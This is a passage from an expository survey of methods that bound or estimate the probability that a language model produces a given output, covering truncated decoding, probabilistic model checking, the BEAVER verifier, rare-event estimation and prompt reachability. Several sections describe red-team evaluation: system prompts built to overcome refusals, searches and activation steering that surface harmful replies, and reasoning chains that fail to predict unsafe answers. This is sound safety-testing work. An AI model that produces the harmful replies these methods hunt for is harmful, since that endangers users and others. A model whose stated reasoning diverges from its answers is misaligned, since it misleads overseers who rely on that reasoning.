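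Some tokens can be proved never to score above all others in a language model, whatever the prompt. The model's last layer computes each token's score from a list of numbers x, using weights specific to that token. Suppose x is a single number and three tokens have the scores −x, 0 and x. The middle token never scores above both of the others, although sampling can pick it with a probability of up to one third. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, look for such tokens in real models. Their test uses linear programming, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities, and either finds an x for which the token scores highest or proves that there is none. They found such tokens in 13 of 150 models, all of them translation models, and in none of the seven language models they tested. Finding an x for which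 a token scores highest doesn't prove that any prompt produces that x.

Other widely used decoding rules still sample, but from a shortened list of tokens. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, define four of them:

| Rule | Tokens it keeps |
|---|---|
| Top-k | the k most probable |
| Top-p | the fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p |
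| Min-p | those with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability |
| ε-sampling | those with a probability above ε |

The sampler rescales the probabilities of the kept tokens to sum to 1 and gives every other token a probability of exactly zero. Li and colleagues point out that exploring every branch of the shortened tree enumerates exactly the strings the sampler can produce. If the search finishes without finding a bad string, this proves that none is reachable from that prompt, but the tree is often still too large to search completely.

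Truncation also makes a lot of ordinary text unreachable. After the words "My name", the language model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, according to *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022). Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 therefore keeps only "is", and "My name was" becomes impossible. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written texts through five open models and counted how often the decoding rule would have dropped the writer's next token. The share was about 18 per cent for top-k with k = 10, and about 8 per cent for both top-k with k = 50 and top-p with p = 0.9. If the exclusions were independent, a rate of 8 per cent would mean that only about one in 4,000 human-written passages of 100 tokens was reachable. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that exclusions can be dependent, so the true share could be quite different.

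An operator who raises k from 10 to 50 therefore invalidates a proof of unreachability without changing the model. Operators may also not know which sampling rule is in force. Temperature alone removes no tokens, but Garcés Arias and colleagues note that default software settings can add truncation, so someone who sets only the temperature may unknowingly sample from a shortened list.

### Checking only the likeliest continuations

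LLMChecker, the tool that Gross and colleagues built, truncates the tree for a different reason. It models plain sampling and drops the unlikely tokens only to save work. The user supplies a prompt, a property in PCTL, a horizon L, two limits called α and k, and a labelling function that turns any text into a whole number, such as a sentiment score. The tool then works as follows:

1. It runs the model on the prompt and sorts the tokens by probability.
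2. It keeps tokens from the top of the list until their probabilities add up to at least α, or until it has k of them.
3. It creates a new state for each kept token and labels the resulting text.
4. It sends all the remaining probability to a terminal state, where the run ends.
5. It repeats this for every new prefix until the texts are L tokens long.
6. It passes the finished chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the probability of the property.

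Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a favour, and the property is that the reply agrees. Let α = 0.9, k = 2 and L = 2. The first token is "I" with probability 0.70 or "Sure" with probability 0.20, and the other 0.10 goes to a terminal state. After "I", the model continues with "cannot" (0.85) or "can" (0.10). After "Sure", it continues with a comma (0.60) or an exclamation mark (0.30). The result is:

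| Reply | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| I cannot | 0.595 | refuses |
| I can | 0.070 | agrees |
| Sure, | 0.120 | agrees |
| Sure! | 0.060 | agrees |
| Anything else | 0.155 | none |

The tool reports 0.25 as the probability of agreeing. The last row is the unresolved mass, the total probability of continuations that the check has not explored or classified. The chatbot can produce these continuations under plain sampling, though never with a truncated sampler, and some of them may also agree. The 0.25 is therefore a lower bound on the probability of agreeing under plain sampling.

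LLMChecker depends on the model concentrating its probability on few tokens. Gross and colleagues tested this on 153 prompts and found that the three likeliest tokens carried more than 90 per cent of the probability on average for the Gemma models, while Llama 2 spread its probability more widely. This makes a great difference to the size of the tree. For the prompt "The player won because", they asked how likely it was that the text would lean towards male terms within five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15:

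| Model | States | Encoding time | Building and checking time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 94 | 7 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.0000 |
| Gemma-2B | 16,913 | 44 minutes | 55 seconds | 0.0020 |
| Genstruct-7B | 28,528 | 51 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.0224 |
| Llama-2-7B | 188,108 | 5.3 hours | 3.9 hours | 0.0003 |
| Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 6.4 hours | 7.0 hours | 0.0365 |

The tool took more than nine hours to analyze five-token continuations from Llama-2-7B, which are shorter than most sentences. It examined only a tiny fraction of them, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² continuations of that length.

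The same query for female terms gave 0.0030 for Mistral-7B and 0.0000 for Llama-2-7B, and Gross and colleagues conclude that both models lean male. The evidence for Llama-2-7B is weak, because its two results differ by about 0.0003 and the replies the tool did not explore may have a thousand times that probability.

These lower bounds are more useful when they are large. One copyright test used the prompt "Lolita, light of my life," from the opening of Vladimir Nabokov's novel. Under plain sampling, the probability that the next five tokens closely matched the original was at least 0.33 for Gemma-7B and at least 0.06 for Gemma-2B. Exploring more branches could only raise these figures. The trees had only about 1,800 states each and took around two minutes.

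Each result concerns one prompt. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock", the probability of male terms changed considerably.

### Harmful continuations behind a refusal

Kapoor and colleagues use the same kind of tree to measure how much probability of a harmful reply remains when a chatbot refuses. Their method, Bounded Continuation Analysis, processes all prefixes of the same length together, so eight tokens take eight rounds of computation. Another language model, used as the labelling function, classifies each finished continuation as harmful or not. With α = 0.99, k = 2 and L = 8, it classifies at most 2⁸ = 256 continuations per prompt.

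Under greedy decoding, four open models refused all 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of safety tests. But the probability of the harmful continuations in the tree was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.004 for the two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Eight tokens are about six words, which is rarely enough to contain anything dangerous. The judge is probably detecting replies that begin to comply, and some of those could still turn into refusals. To find out whether the measure predicts full replies, Kapoor and colleagues took 540 prompts based on 30 of the requests, sampled 100 replies to each, and had a second judge label them. They then ranked the prompts by harmful probability in the tree and by share of harmful replies. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B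 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The measure therefore helps identify which prompts are riskier, and because two different judges were used, the agreement is less likely to come from the quirks of one. However, a rank correlation does not show that a value of 0.2 corresponds to harmful replies 20 per cent of the time. The 540 prompts were also rewordings meant to get past the refusals, so the comparison does not directly test the figures for the plain requests.

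### What a result of zero means

Some of these results are zero to four decimal places. Under plain sampling, every string has positive probability, so the true probability can't be exactly zero if any string within the horizon has the property. A zero from a truncated tree means that the checker found no such string among the continuations it kept, or that the ones it found have a total probability that rounds to zero. How reassuring this is depends on the coverage, which is the share of the total probability that those continuations carry.

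The settings guarantee a minimum. If the kept tokens carry at least α of the probability at every prefix, then at least α remains after one step, α × α after two and αᴸ after L. In the example of the favour, the guarantee is 0.9² = 0.81 and the actual coverage 0.845. For the published checks, the guarantees are:

| Check | α | k | L | αᴸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, LLMChecker | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
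| Copyright, LLMChecker | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0.59 |
| Readability, LLMChecker | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 0.006 |
| Harm, Bounded Continuation Analysis | 0.99 | 2 | 8 | 0.92 |

In the gender test, up to 67 per cent of the probability may have gone unexplored. The result of 0.0003 for Llama-2-7B is therefore compatible with any true value from 0.0003 to about 0.67. The readability test estimated how likely a text was to stay above a certain reading score for ten tokens, and the result for Llama-2-7B was 0.0000. The settings for this test guarantee only that the tree covers at least 0.6 per cent of the probability. The actual coverage may have been much higher in both tests, but Gross and colleagues do not report it.

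Even these minimums hold only if the cap k never takes effect. When the k most likely tokens have a total probability below α, the tool still keeps only those k, and the guarantee fails, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. With k = 2, their 0.92 requires the top two tokens to have a combined probability of 99 per cent at every prefix in the tree. If the combined probability is 80 per cent at each prefix, the coverage is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. A chatbot's output may be predictable enough to meet the 99 per cent condition in the middle of a stock refusal. But if even the Gemma models need three tokens to pass 90 per cent on average, the cap probably takes effect often.

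Gross and colleagues compared two values of the cap k for Gemma-2B, with a horizon of two tokens and α = 0.9. With k = 32,000, the tree had 9,637 states and the gender query returned 0.005. With k = 9, the tree had 499 states and the query returned 0.004. The smaller tree took much less work but missed about a fifth of the probability after only two steps.

The cap also affects the comparison between chatbots. The 0.211 for Mistral-7B and the 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B are both lower bounds, so we can't be sure that Llama is safer on these requests without knowing how much of its probability the tree left out. The correlation with sampled replies makes this plausible, but it compares prompts within each model, so it doesn't establish which model is safer. Reporting the unresolved mass next to each result would also give an upper bound.

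Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, report how much probability their tool left unresolved. They checked a small model that plans the manufacturing steps for a machine part, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. The tool drops any token with a probability below 0.5 per cent, as well as any path that has become too unlikely. One version of the model, trained on 15 per cent of the data, produced correct greedy plans for all 5,488 test parts, but on average 9.3 per cent of its probability went to continuations that the tool had dropped. For a less trained version, the explored trees for 5,880 parts contained no plan with its steps in the wrong order, but 15.5 per cent of the probability was unresolved. Spieker and colleagues state that finding no violations in this way does not certify that there are none.

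The results for the second model, which writes chemical formulas as text, show that a zero can be misleading. The model has a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, and the trees had 13,150 states on average. For 110 of 200 prompts, the tool found no chemically valid molecule. But the prompts were short fragments such as "C" and "CC", which are easy to extend to a valid molecule within the horizon of 20 tokens. Plain sampling therefore reaches valid molecules with positive probability, though perhaps a very small one.

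Longer replies lower the guaranteed coverage and enlarge the tree. With α = 0.99, the guaranteed coverage falls from 0.92 after eight tokens to 0.37 after 100 and 0.007 after 500. To guarantee coverage of 0.9 over 100 tokens, α would have to be about 0.999, so the checker would have to keep more tokens at each step. Even if it kept an average of only 1.5 tokens per prefix, the tree would have about 4 × 10¹⁷ branches after 100 tokens.

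A result of zero does amount to a proof if the deployed system drops every token that the checker drops. Suppose an operator runs Llama-2-7B at temperature 1 with top-k sampling at k = 15 and top-p at p = 0.8. These rules never keep a token that LLMChecker drops at α = 0.8 and k = 15, so the tree contains everything the system can write in its first five tokens. An exact zero shows that no run from this prompt reaches the property within five tokens, provided the labelling function is correct. Results above zero need a correction, because the sampler redistributes the probability of the dropped tokens among those it keeps. For the chatbot asked for a favour, top-k sampling with k = 2 raises the probability of agreeing from 0.25 to 0.30.

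## Two-sided bounds on the probability of an output

For the chatbot asked for a favour, the truncated tree gave a lower bound of 0.25 and left 0.155 unresolved, so the true probability that it agrees lies between 0.25 and 0.405. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier of the same name built on this idea. The verifier checks one prompt at a time and reports both ends of the interval, which narrows as it explores more of the tree.

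### The tree and its frontier

BEAVER takes a prompt, a model whose next-token probabilities it can read, and any deterministic function that labels whether a complete reply has a given property. A reply is complete when the model emits its end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The bounds apply to the property as the function labels it, even if some labels are wrong.

The verifier stores the prefixes it has explored in a tree that starts from the empty reply. The leaves of this tree are called the frontier, and they fall into three groups: complete replies that satisfy the property, complete replies that violate it, and unresolved leaves, which are either incomplete or not yet labelled. The probabilities of all the leaves add up to 1, so the probability that a reply satisfies the property has these bounds:

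lower bound = satisfying mass

upper bound = satisfying mass + unresolved mass = 1 − violating mass

At each step, BEAVER picks the unresolved leaf with the highest probability. If the leaf is a complete reply, the labelling function classifies it without a forward pass. If it is incomplete, one forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token, and each continuation becomes a new leaf. This expansion changes neither bound, because the probabilities of the new leaves add up to that of the old one. A satisfying reply raises the lower bound and a violating reply lowers the upper bound. The interval therefore never widens, and the bounds are valid whenever the user stops.

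The user also sets a tolerance ε, and the search ends when no unresolved leaf has a probability above ε. With vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens, BEAVER can't store every continuation, so it drops the least likely ones and adds their probability to the upper bound. This widens the interval but keeps it sound.

### A small tree by hand

Suppose the property is that the chatbot does not agree to the favour. Replies have at most two tokens, as before, and the tolerance is 0.05. The unexplored first tokens have a total probability of 0.10, and we assume that none has a probability above 0.05.

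| Step | Likeliest unresolved leaf | Probability | Action | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty reply) | 1 | expand | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | I | 0.70 | expand | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | I cannot | 0.595 | label: satisfies | 0.595 to 1 |
| 4 | Sure | 0.20 | expand | 0.595 to 1 |
| 5 | Sure, | 0.12 | label: violates | 0.595 to 0.88 |
| 6 | I can | 0.07 | label: violates | 0.595 to 0.81 |
| 7 | Sure! | 0.06 | label: violates | 0.595 to 0.75 |

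After three forward passes, the probability of not agreeing lies between 0.595 and 0.75.

Users often want only a verdict. Wadhwa and colleagues set a threshold of 0.9 and call a prompt "risky" if the upper bound is below 0.9, "safe" if the lower bound is at least 0.9, and "open" otherwise. The prompt in the example gets the label "risky" at step 5.

When later text can't undo a violation, BEAVER can label the prefix as violating before the reply ends. In Wadhwa and colleagues' example, a model answers a request to list files with shell commands, and any command that deletes files or changes permissions is a violation. Checking only complete replies takes eight forward passes and gives an upper bound of 0.91, which leaves the prompt undecided. Labelling the bad prefixes immediately takes three fewer passes and lowers the bound to 0.83, so the prompt is classified as risky.

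### Why the likeliest leaf comes first

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expansion reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes. The proof relies on the fact that a prefix is at least as probable as any sequence that extends it.

To reach the tolerance ε, a verifier must expand every incomplete prefix with a probability above ε. If it has not expanded one of them, then either that prefix or a shorter one leading to it is still an unresolved leaf. A shorter prefix is at least as probable, so in either case the leaf has a probability above ε and the verifier has not reached the tolerance.

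BEAVER expands exactly the leaves whose probability is above ε. New leaves are never more probable than the leaf they came from, so the probabilities of the leaves it picks never rise from one step to the next, and it stops when they fall to ε. A reply has only one prefix of a given length, so fewer than 1/ε prefixes of that length can have a probability above ε. For replies of up to 32 tokens and a tolerance ε of 0.001, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 passes.

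The theorem is about reaching a tolerance, which is different from reaching a verdict. A leaf with a probability of 0.3 may split into thousands of phrasings that resolve nothing, while one with 0.2 may end at the next token. In one test on insecure code, a rule that favoured branches where violations had already been found left 122 of 300 prompts without a verdict, compared with 143 for BEAVER's rule, but it used 30 per cent more passes.

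### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks:

- **Privacy:** the prompt lists five names with their email addresses and then a sixth name. A reply violates the property if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the leaked Enron emails. Replies have at most 16 tokens.
- **Secure code:** the prompt is C or C++ code that stops just before a line known to be insecure. A reply of up to 32 tokens violates the property if a code scanner flags it.
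- **Toxicity:** the model finishes a provocative sentence in up to 32 tokens, and a classifier decides whether the result is toxic.

Each task had 300 prompts. Every prompt paired a request with a system prompt designed to overcome refusals, so the results describe models under attack. The numbers of risky, safe and open prompts were:

| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
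| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER used an average of 19 forward passes per prompt for privacy, 1,139 for secure code and 538 for toxicity. Secure code and toxicity took about two minutes per prompt.

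Across the five models, 46 per cent of the secure-code prompts stayed open, compared with 21 per cent for toxicity and 6 per cent for privacy. A model has few plausible options when writing an email address, but many ways to continue a program. More computation reduces the number of open prompts slowly. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, lowering the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 took about five times as many passes and still left 99 of the 300 prompts open. Most of the prompts this settled were safe.

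"Safe" is also a weak verdict here, because it allows a violation probability of up to 10 per cent. A programmer who sent a "safe" secure-code prompt 1,000 times could get insecure code about 100 times. BEAVER could not verify a much stricter threshold with these settings. To show that at most one reply in a million is insecure, it would have to find satisfying replies with a total probability of at least 0.999999. On secure code, the continuations it dropped to save memory had an average total probability of 0.024, which is 24,000 times the one-in-a-million limit.

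The results apply to plain sampling at temperature 1. Deployed models often use narrower settings, which are easier to verify. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, a temperature of 0.7 with top-p at 0.8 and top-k at 20 reduced the number of open prompts from 144 to 9 and the average number of passes from 1,134 to 305. Of the other prompts, 102 were risky and 189 were safe.

### From single prompts to a population of prompts

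The 300 prompts for each task were a random sample from a population that combined every request with 100 to 200 generated system prompts. BEAVER found 155 of the 300 secure-code prompts risky for Llama-3.3-70B. With 95 per cent confidence, the share of the population that BEAVER would find risky is therefore between 45.9 and 57.4 per cent (Clopper–Pearson interval).

Only the lower end bounds the true share of risky prompts, because open prompts count as not risky and the true share may be higher than the share BEAVER finds. In this sample 120 prompts were open, and if all of them were risky, the share would be 92 per cent rather than 52. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 45.9 per cent of the population is risky, but the certificate gives no useful upper limit.

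For privacy, the lower limit was at least 42 per cent for every model, and the five intervals overlapped, so the test does not show which model leaks least. The certificates also depend on the chosen population of prompts. A different set of system prompts would need a new sample, and ordinary users' prompts could give very different results.

*Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) extends statistical certificates to multi-turn conversations. Its method relies on sampling throughout and does not enumerate the replies.

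### Do answers follow the reasoning?

Reasoning models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and people sometimes read the chain to judge whether the answer will be safe. Wadhwa and colleagues tested this practice on two such models. They sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task, then used BEAVER to bound the probability that the answer following each chain would contain a violation.

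On toxicity, chains that decided to refuse rarely led to an answer that BEAVER found risky: 6 of 103 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 9 of 301 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. But BEAVER could certify only one of those 301 answers as safe, because a refusal can take many forms, each with a probability below the tolerance. The other 291 were undecided, so the 3 per cent found risky for this model is a minimum.

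On secure code, the chain was a poor predictor of the answer. When the code drafted in the chain passed the scanner, the answer was still risky for 11 of 49 chains from the first model and 80 of 164 from the second. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line and the answer included it, so these results do not show that the models switched from secure to insecure code.

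### Enumeration and sampling

In the main experiments, Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete replies. This verifier labels each new reply and adds its exact probability to the satisfying or violating mass. Its bounds are also sound, but a repeated reply doesn't tighten them, and every sample requires a forward pass for each token. On toxicity, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the passes. On secure code, BEAVER found 592 risky prompts across the five models and left 694 open, while the sampling verifier found 485 and left 889 open.

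Testers usually use samples differently, to estimate a rate with some margin of error, and this works well for a loose threshold. Suppose a tester draws 29 replies to a secure-code prompt and the scanner flags none. If the violation probability were 10 per cent or more, the chance of 29 clean replies would be at most 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. The tester can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below 10 per cent. At 32 tokens each, the 29 replies take 928 forward passes, fewer than BEAVER's average for this task. Sampling could probably settle many of the open prompts this way, although each conclusion would have a small chance of being wrong.

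For rare events, the number of samples becomes the problem. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a violation has a probability below one in a million, a tester needs n clean samples such that

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,000,000.

Sampling three million replies of 500 tokens each takes 1.5 billion forward passes for a single prompt. For those samples to be likely to contain no violations, the true probability of a violation must also be well below one in a million, because at exactly that rate they would contain three on average.

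### Searching for rare violations

A verifier can instead look for violations directly. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply to one prompt. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies and record the network's internal activations for each set. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. Their search favours probable prefixes whose activations point in this direction. When the labelling function labels a prefix harmful, the search adds its probability to the bound and moves on to other prefixes.

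The method assumes that a harmful prefix stays harmful whatever follows it. A poor direction makes the search find less, but the bound is still sound because it counts only harmful text that the search has found.

In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. At temperature 1 and with a budget of 1,000 tokens, their search proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful reply and gave an upper bound of 0.052 with 95 per cent confidence, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. For Phi-4 and a similar question, the lower bound was only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A bound this small adds little, because softmax already guarantees that such replies are possible, but the search also returns the harmful replies themselves, which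 developers can use in training.

A one-sided bound can never show that a prompt is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' one-sided search and ran it on 50 prompts per task for two models, with the same budget per prompt as BEAVER. On secure code it found 12 risky prompts for one model and 13 for the other, compared with BEAVER's 19 and 18. On toxicity it found 6 and 20, compared with 8 and 47. However, a prompt counted as risky only if the probability of a violation was above 10 per cent, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer violations. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would normally stop long before it reached a reply with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷.

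### Estimating rare outputs

If an estimate is enough, a tester can use importance sampling, which means sampling from a model that misbehaves more often and correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the unsafe model by adding a vector to the original model's activations. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If those probabilities are 0.00001 and 0.02, the reply counts as 0.0005 of a violation. The estimate is the average over all samples, with harmless replies counting as zero.

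On 313 harmful requests, these estimates generally agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They are correct on average, but a single run gives no guarantee. If the unsafe model rarely produces some kind of harmful reply that the original does produce, a run can miss it and give an estimate that is too low. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge.

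Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 replies to each request directly. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of the requests under greedy decoding, but to 74 per cent of them at least once in 10,000 samples. For one question to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 under the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings. Direct sampling could not confirm the lower figure, but a difference this large suggests that we can learn little about one wording from a bound for another.

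In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of an output without using an unsafe model. They generate many replies in parallel and pause at intervals to copy the promising ones and discard some of the others, adjusting each reply's weight so that the estimate stays correct on average. They tested this on a small story-writing model with a prompt that leads to a toxic story with probability about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With 14,336 samples per run, the best-performing versions averaged close to this value over 40 runs. But the spread between runs was larger than the value, so any one run could be far off.

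In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) instead predict a lower bound on the number of replies a model will give to a prompt before an unsafe one appears.

Other methods deal with rare prompts rather than rare replies. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p of a behaviour for each prompt in a test set and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to predict p for the worst prompt in a much larger set. In misuse tests that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

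The forecast assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the linear trend continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. They did not test it against attackers who adapt their prompts to the model.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study the probability that a random prompt makes a given token the model's top choice, when that probability is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They found that methods that search through prompts often return zero for the rarest tokens, because they never find a prompt that makes the token the top choice. Methods that work on the network's activations avoid this, but they assume a simplified distribution of activations, and their estimates can be biased when the real distribution differs. The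 experiments used transformers with only one, two or four layers.

### Why long replies defeat enumeration

BEAVER's bounds require none of these statistical assumptions, but they depend on replies being short. Suppose a model has only two possible tokens at each step, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which makes its output far more predictable than most text. After 66 tokens, even the most likely reply has a probability below 0.001, so a search with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop before completing any reply of that length.

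A smaller tolerance does not solve the problem. In this example, a verifier would need about 3,400 different replies to cover half the total probability if each reply had 32 tokens, and about 10⁶⁹ if each had 500 tokens, an ordinary length for a chatbot's answer. A different search order would not lower these counts, because they already assume that the verifier takes the most likely replies first.

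When replies are long, BEAVER can still find a prompt risky if violations appear early and later text can't undo them. But to find a prompt safe, it has to follow replies with a total probability of 0.9 to the end. Cutting replies off at 32 tokens avoids this work, but then the verdict doesn't cover anything the model writes after that point.

Sampling a 500-token reply takes about 16 times as many forward passes as sampling a 32-token reply, but the number of clean replies needed for a given bound does not depend on their length.

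## Searching over all prompts

BEAVER's bounds apply to one prompt at a time. An attacker can choose the prompt, and ordinary users write prompts that nobody has tested, so a safety claim often has to cover every possible prompt. Checking such a claim means determining whether any prompt leads the model to a given output.

Softmax makes every string reachable under plain sampling, so researchers mostly study reachability under greedy decoding. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts.

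### A language model as a control system

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as an aircraft, into a desired state. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) apply it to prompts. The state is again the prefix. At each step the user either adds a token, which is the control input, or lets the model add one. The output is the last few tokens of the text.

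The user can put a prompt of at most k tokens in front of a fixed text x₀. The reachable output set contains every output that the model produces directly after x₀ for at least one such prompt. The definition excludes the trivial case in which the user types the output.

Suppose a model has four tokens, A to D, and the user may add at most one token before x₀. The model answers B with no prompt, B with prompt A or B, D with prompt C, and A with prompt D. The reachable output set is therefore {A, B, D}. Allowing longer prompts might add C to the set but could not remove anything.

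A model is fully controllable if every output is reachable from every fixed text. Nobody can test this in practice, so Bhargava and colleagues define a statistical version, k-ε controllability. A tester draws pairs of a fixed text and a target output from a dataset. The model is k-ε controllable on that dataset if the target lies outside the reachable set for at most a fraction ε of the pairs. If the dataset pairs x₀ with each of the four tokens equally often, the toy model meets this definition with k = 1 and ε = 0.25.

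### What prompt searches found

Bhargava and colleagues tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, three models from 2023. The fixed texts were Wikipedia passages, and each target was a single token. For prompts of up to three tokens, they used a greedy method that they had devised. For prompts of four to ten tokens, they used an existing method that follows the network's gradients to decide which tokens to swap. The search stopped at the first prompt that worked. The results for Falcon-7B were:

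| Target token | Reached with at most 10 added tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that actually came next | 97.2% |
| The model's 75 likeliest next tokens | 89.4% |
| Tokens drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46.4% |

All three models reached at least 97 per cent of the 5,000 pairs in the first test and at least 85 per cent in the second. The second figure pools all 75 targets for 25 passages, so some of the 75 may have been reachable less than 85 per cent of the time.

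In the third test, the search sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely by adding four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens it reached, prompt length hardly depended on how unlikely the token was initially. A tiny probability after one prompt is therefore poor evidence that no other prompt can produce an output.

Each success in these tests gives a prompt that reaches the target, but a failure means only that the search did not find one. The 46.4 per cent is therefore a lower bound on the share of reachable targets, and a better search could raise it. Bhargava and colleagues write that "over half were unreachable", which the test cannot show, though elsewhere they acknowledge that such searches give only a lower bound.

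The tests also differed from ordinary chatbot use. The prompt came before the fixed text, whereas chatbot users usually write after the operator's instructions. The target was also one token rather than a whole reply.

### Proofs that cover every prompt

An upper bound on the reachable set requires a proof, which Bhargava and colleagues give for a single attention head. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. At each position, an attention head then computes a weighted average of vectors derived from these embeddings.

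Suppose the fixed text alone would give the average Y, and the target is a different vector. Part of Y may point at right angles to the target. To hit the target exactly, the prompt has to cancel this part, whose length we can call Y⊥. Each prompt token can contribute only a limited amount, so no prompt of k tokens reaches the target if

Y⊥ > kγ, where γ = e^α σM/g.

Here M is the length of the longest embedding the prompt may contain, and σ is the largest factor by which the head can stretch an embedding. Before the head rescales its weights to add up to 1, a prompt token can receive a weight of at most e^α, and the fixed text has total weight g. With Y⊥ = 1 and γ = 0.2, the target is unreachable for prompts of up to four tokens, but the theorem does not determine whether longer prompts can reach it.

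The theorem bounds the vectors that one head can produce. A language model has many heads, with other operations between them, so the bound does not show that any particular token is unreachable. It may also be loose, because α increases with the size of the embeddings and γ grows exponentially with α.

The last layer gives firmer results, because every prompt passes through it. Grivas and colleagues, for example, use linear programming to test for tokens that can never get the top score. The layer also limits how a model can rank its tokens. If the layer computes the scores of four tokens from only two numbers, at most 12 of the 24 rankings can occur. In a large model, which scores tens of thousands of tokens from a few thousand numbers, almost all rankings are impossible.

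Two proposals use such limits to identify which model produced an output. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) relies on a model's scores lying on an ellipse that depends on its weights. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) uses the rankings, and finds that any change to the weights changes the signature completely. A proof that some ranking is unreachable may therefore no longer hold after the next update. The proof also concerns the scores of the whole vocabulary, but a user reading the text sees only the tokens the model picked.

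*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deterministic model cannot have more reachable outputs than inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens and 10¹⁰⁰ output strings of 20 tokens, so under greedy decoding these prompts can reach at most about one in 10⁵⁰ of the strings. This counting argument doesn't identify the unreachable strings, and nearly all of the 10¹⁰⁰ are gibberish. It also no longer rules out any outputs once the prompt can be as long as the output, and a user who can write prompts of about that length can often get a text simply by asking the model to repeat it.

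### Sampling prompts instead of searching

The main method in *GenCtrl* treats the model as a black box. The user chooses a distribution of prompts and a way of measuring replies, such as a formality score from 0 to 1. Since the replies may never score exactly 0.5, the user divides the scale into N bins and records which bins the replies fall into. Cheng and colleagues ignore any bin that a random prompt reaches with probability below a small threshold p.

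They prove how many samples are enough to find all the other bins. The chance that m independent samples all miss a given one of them is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the user needs

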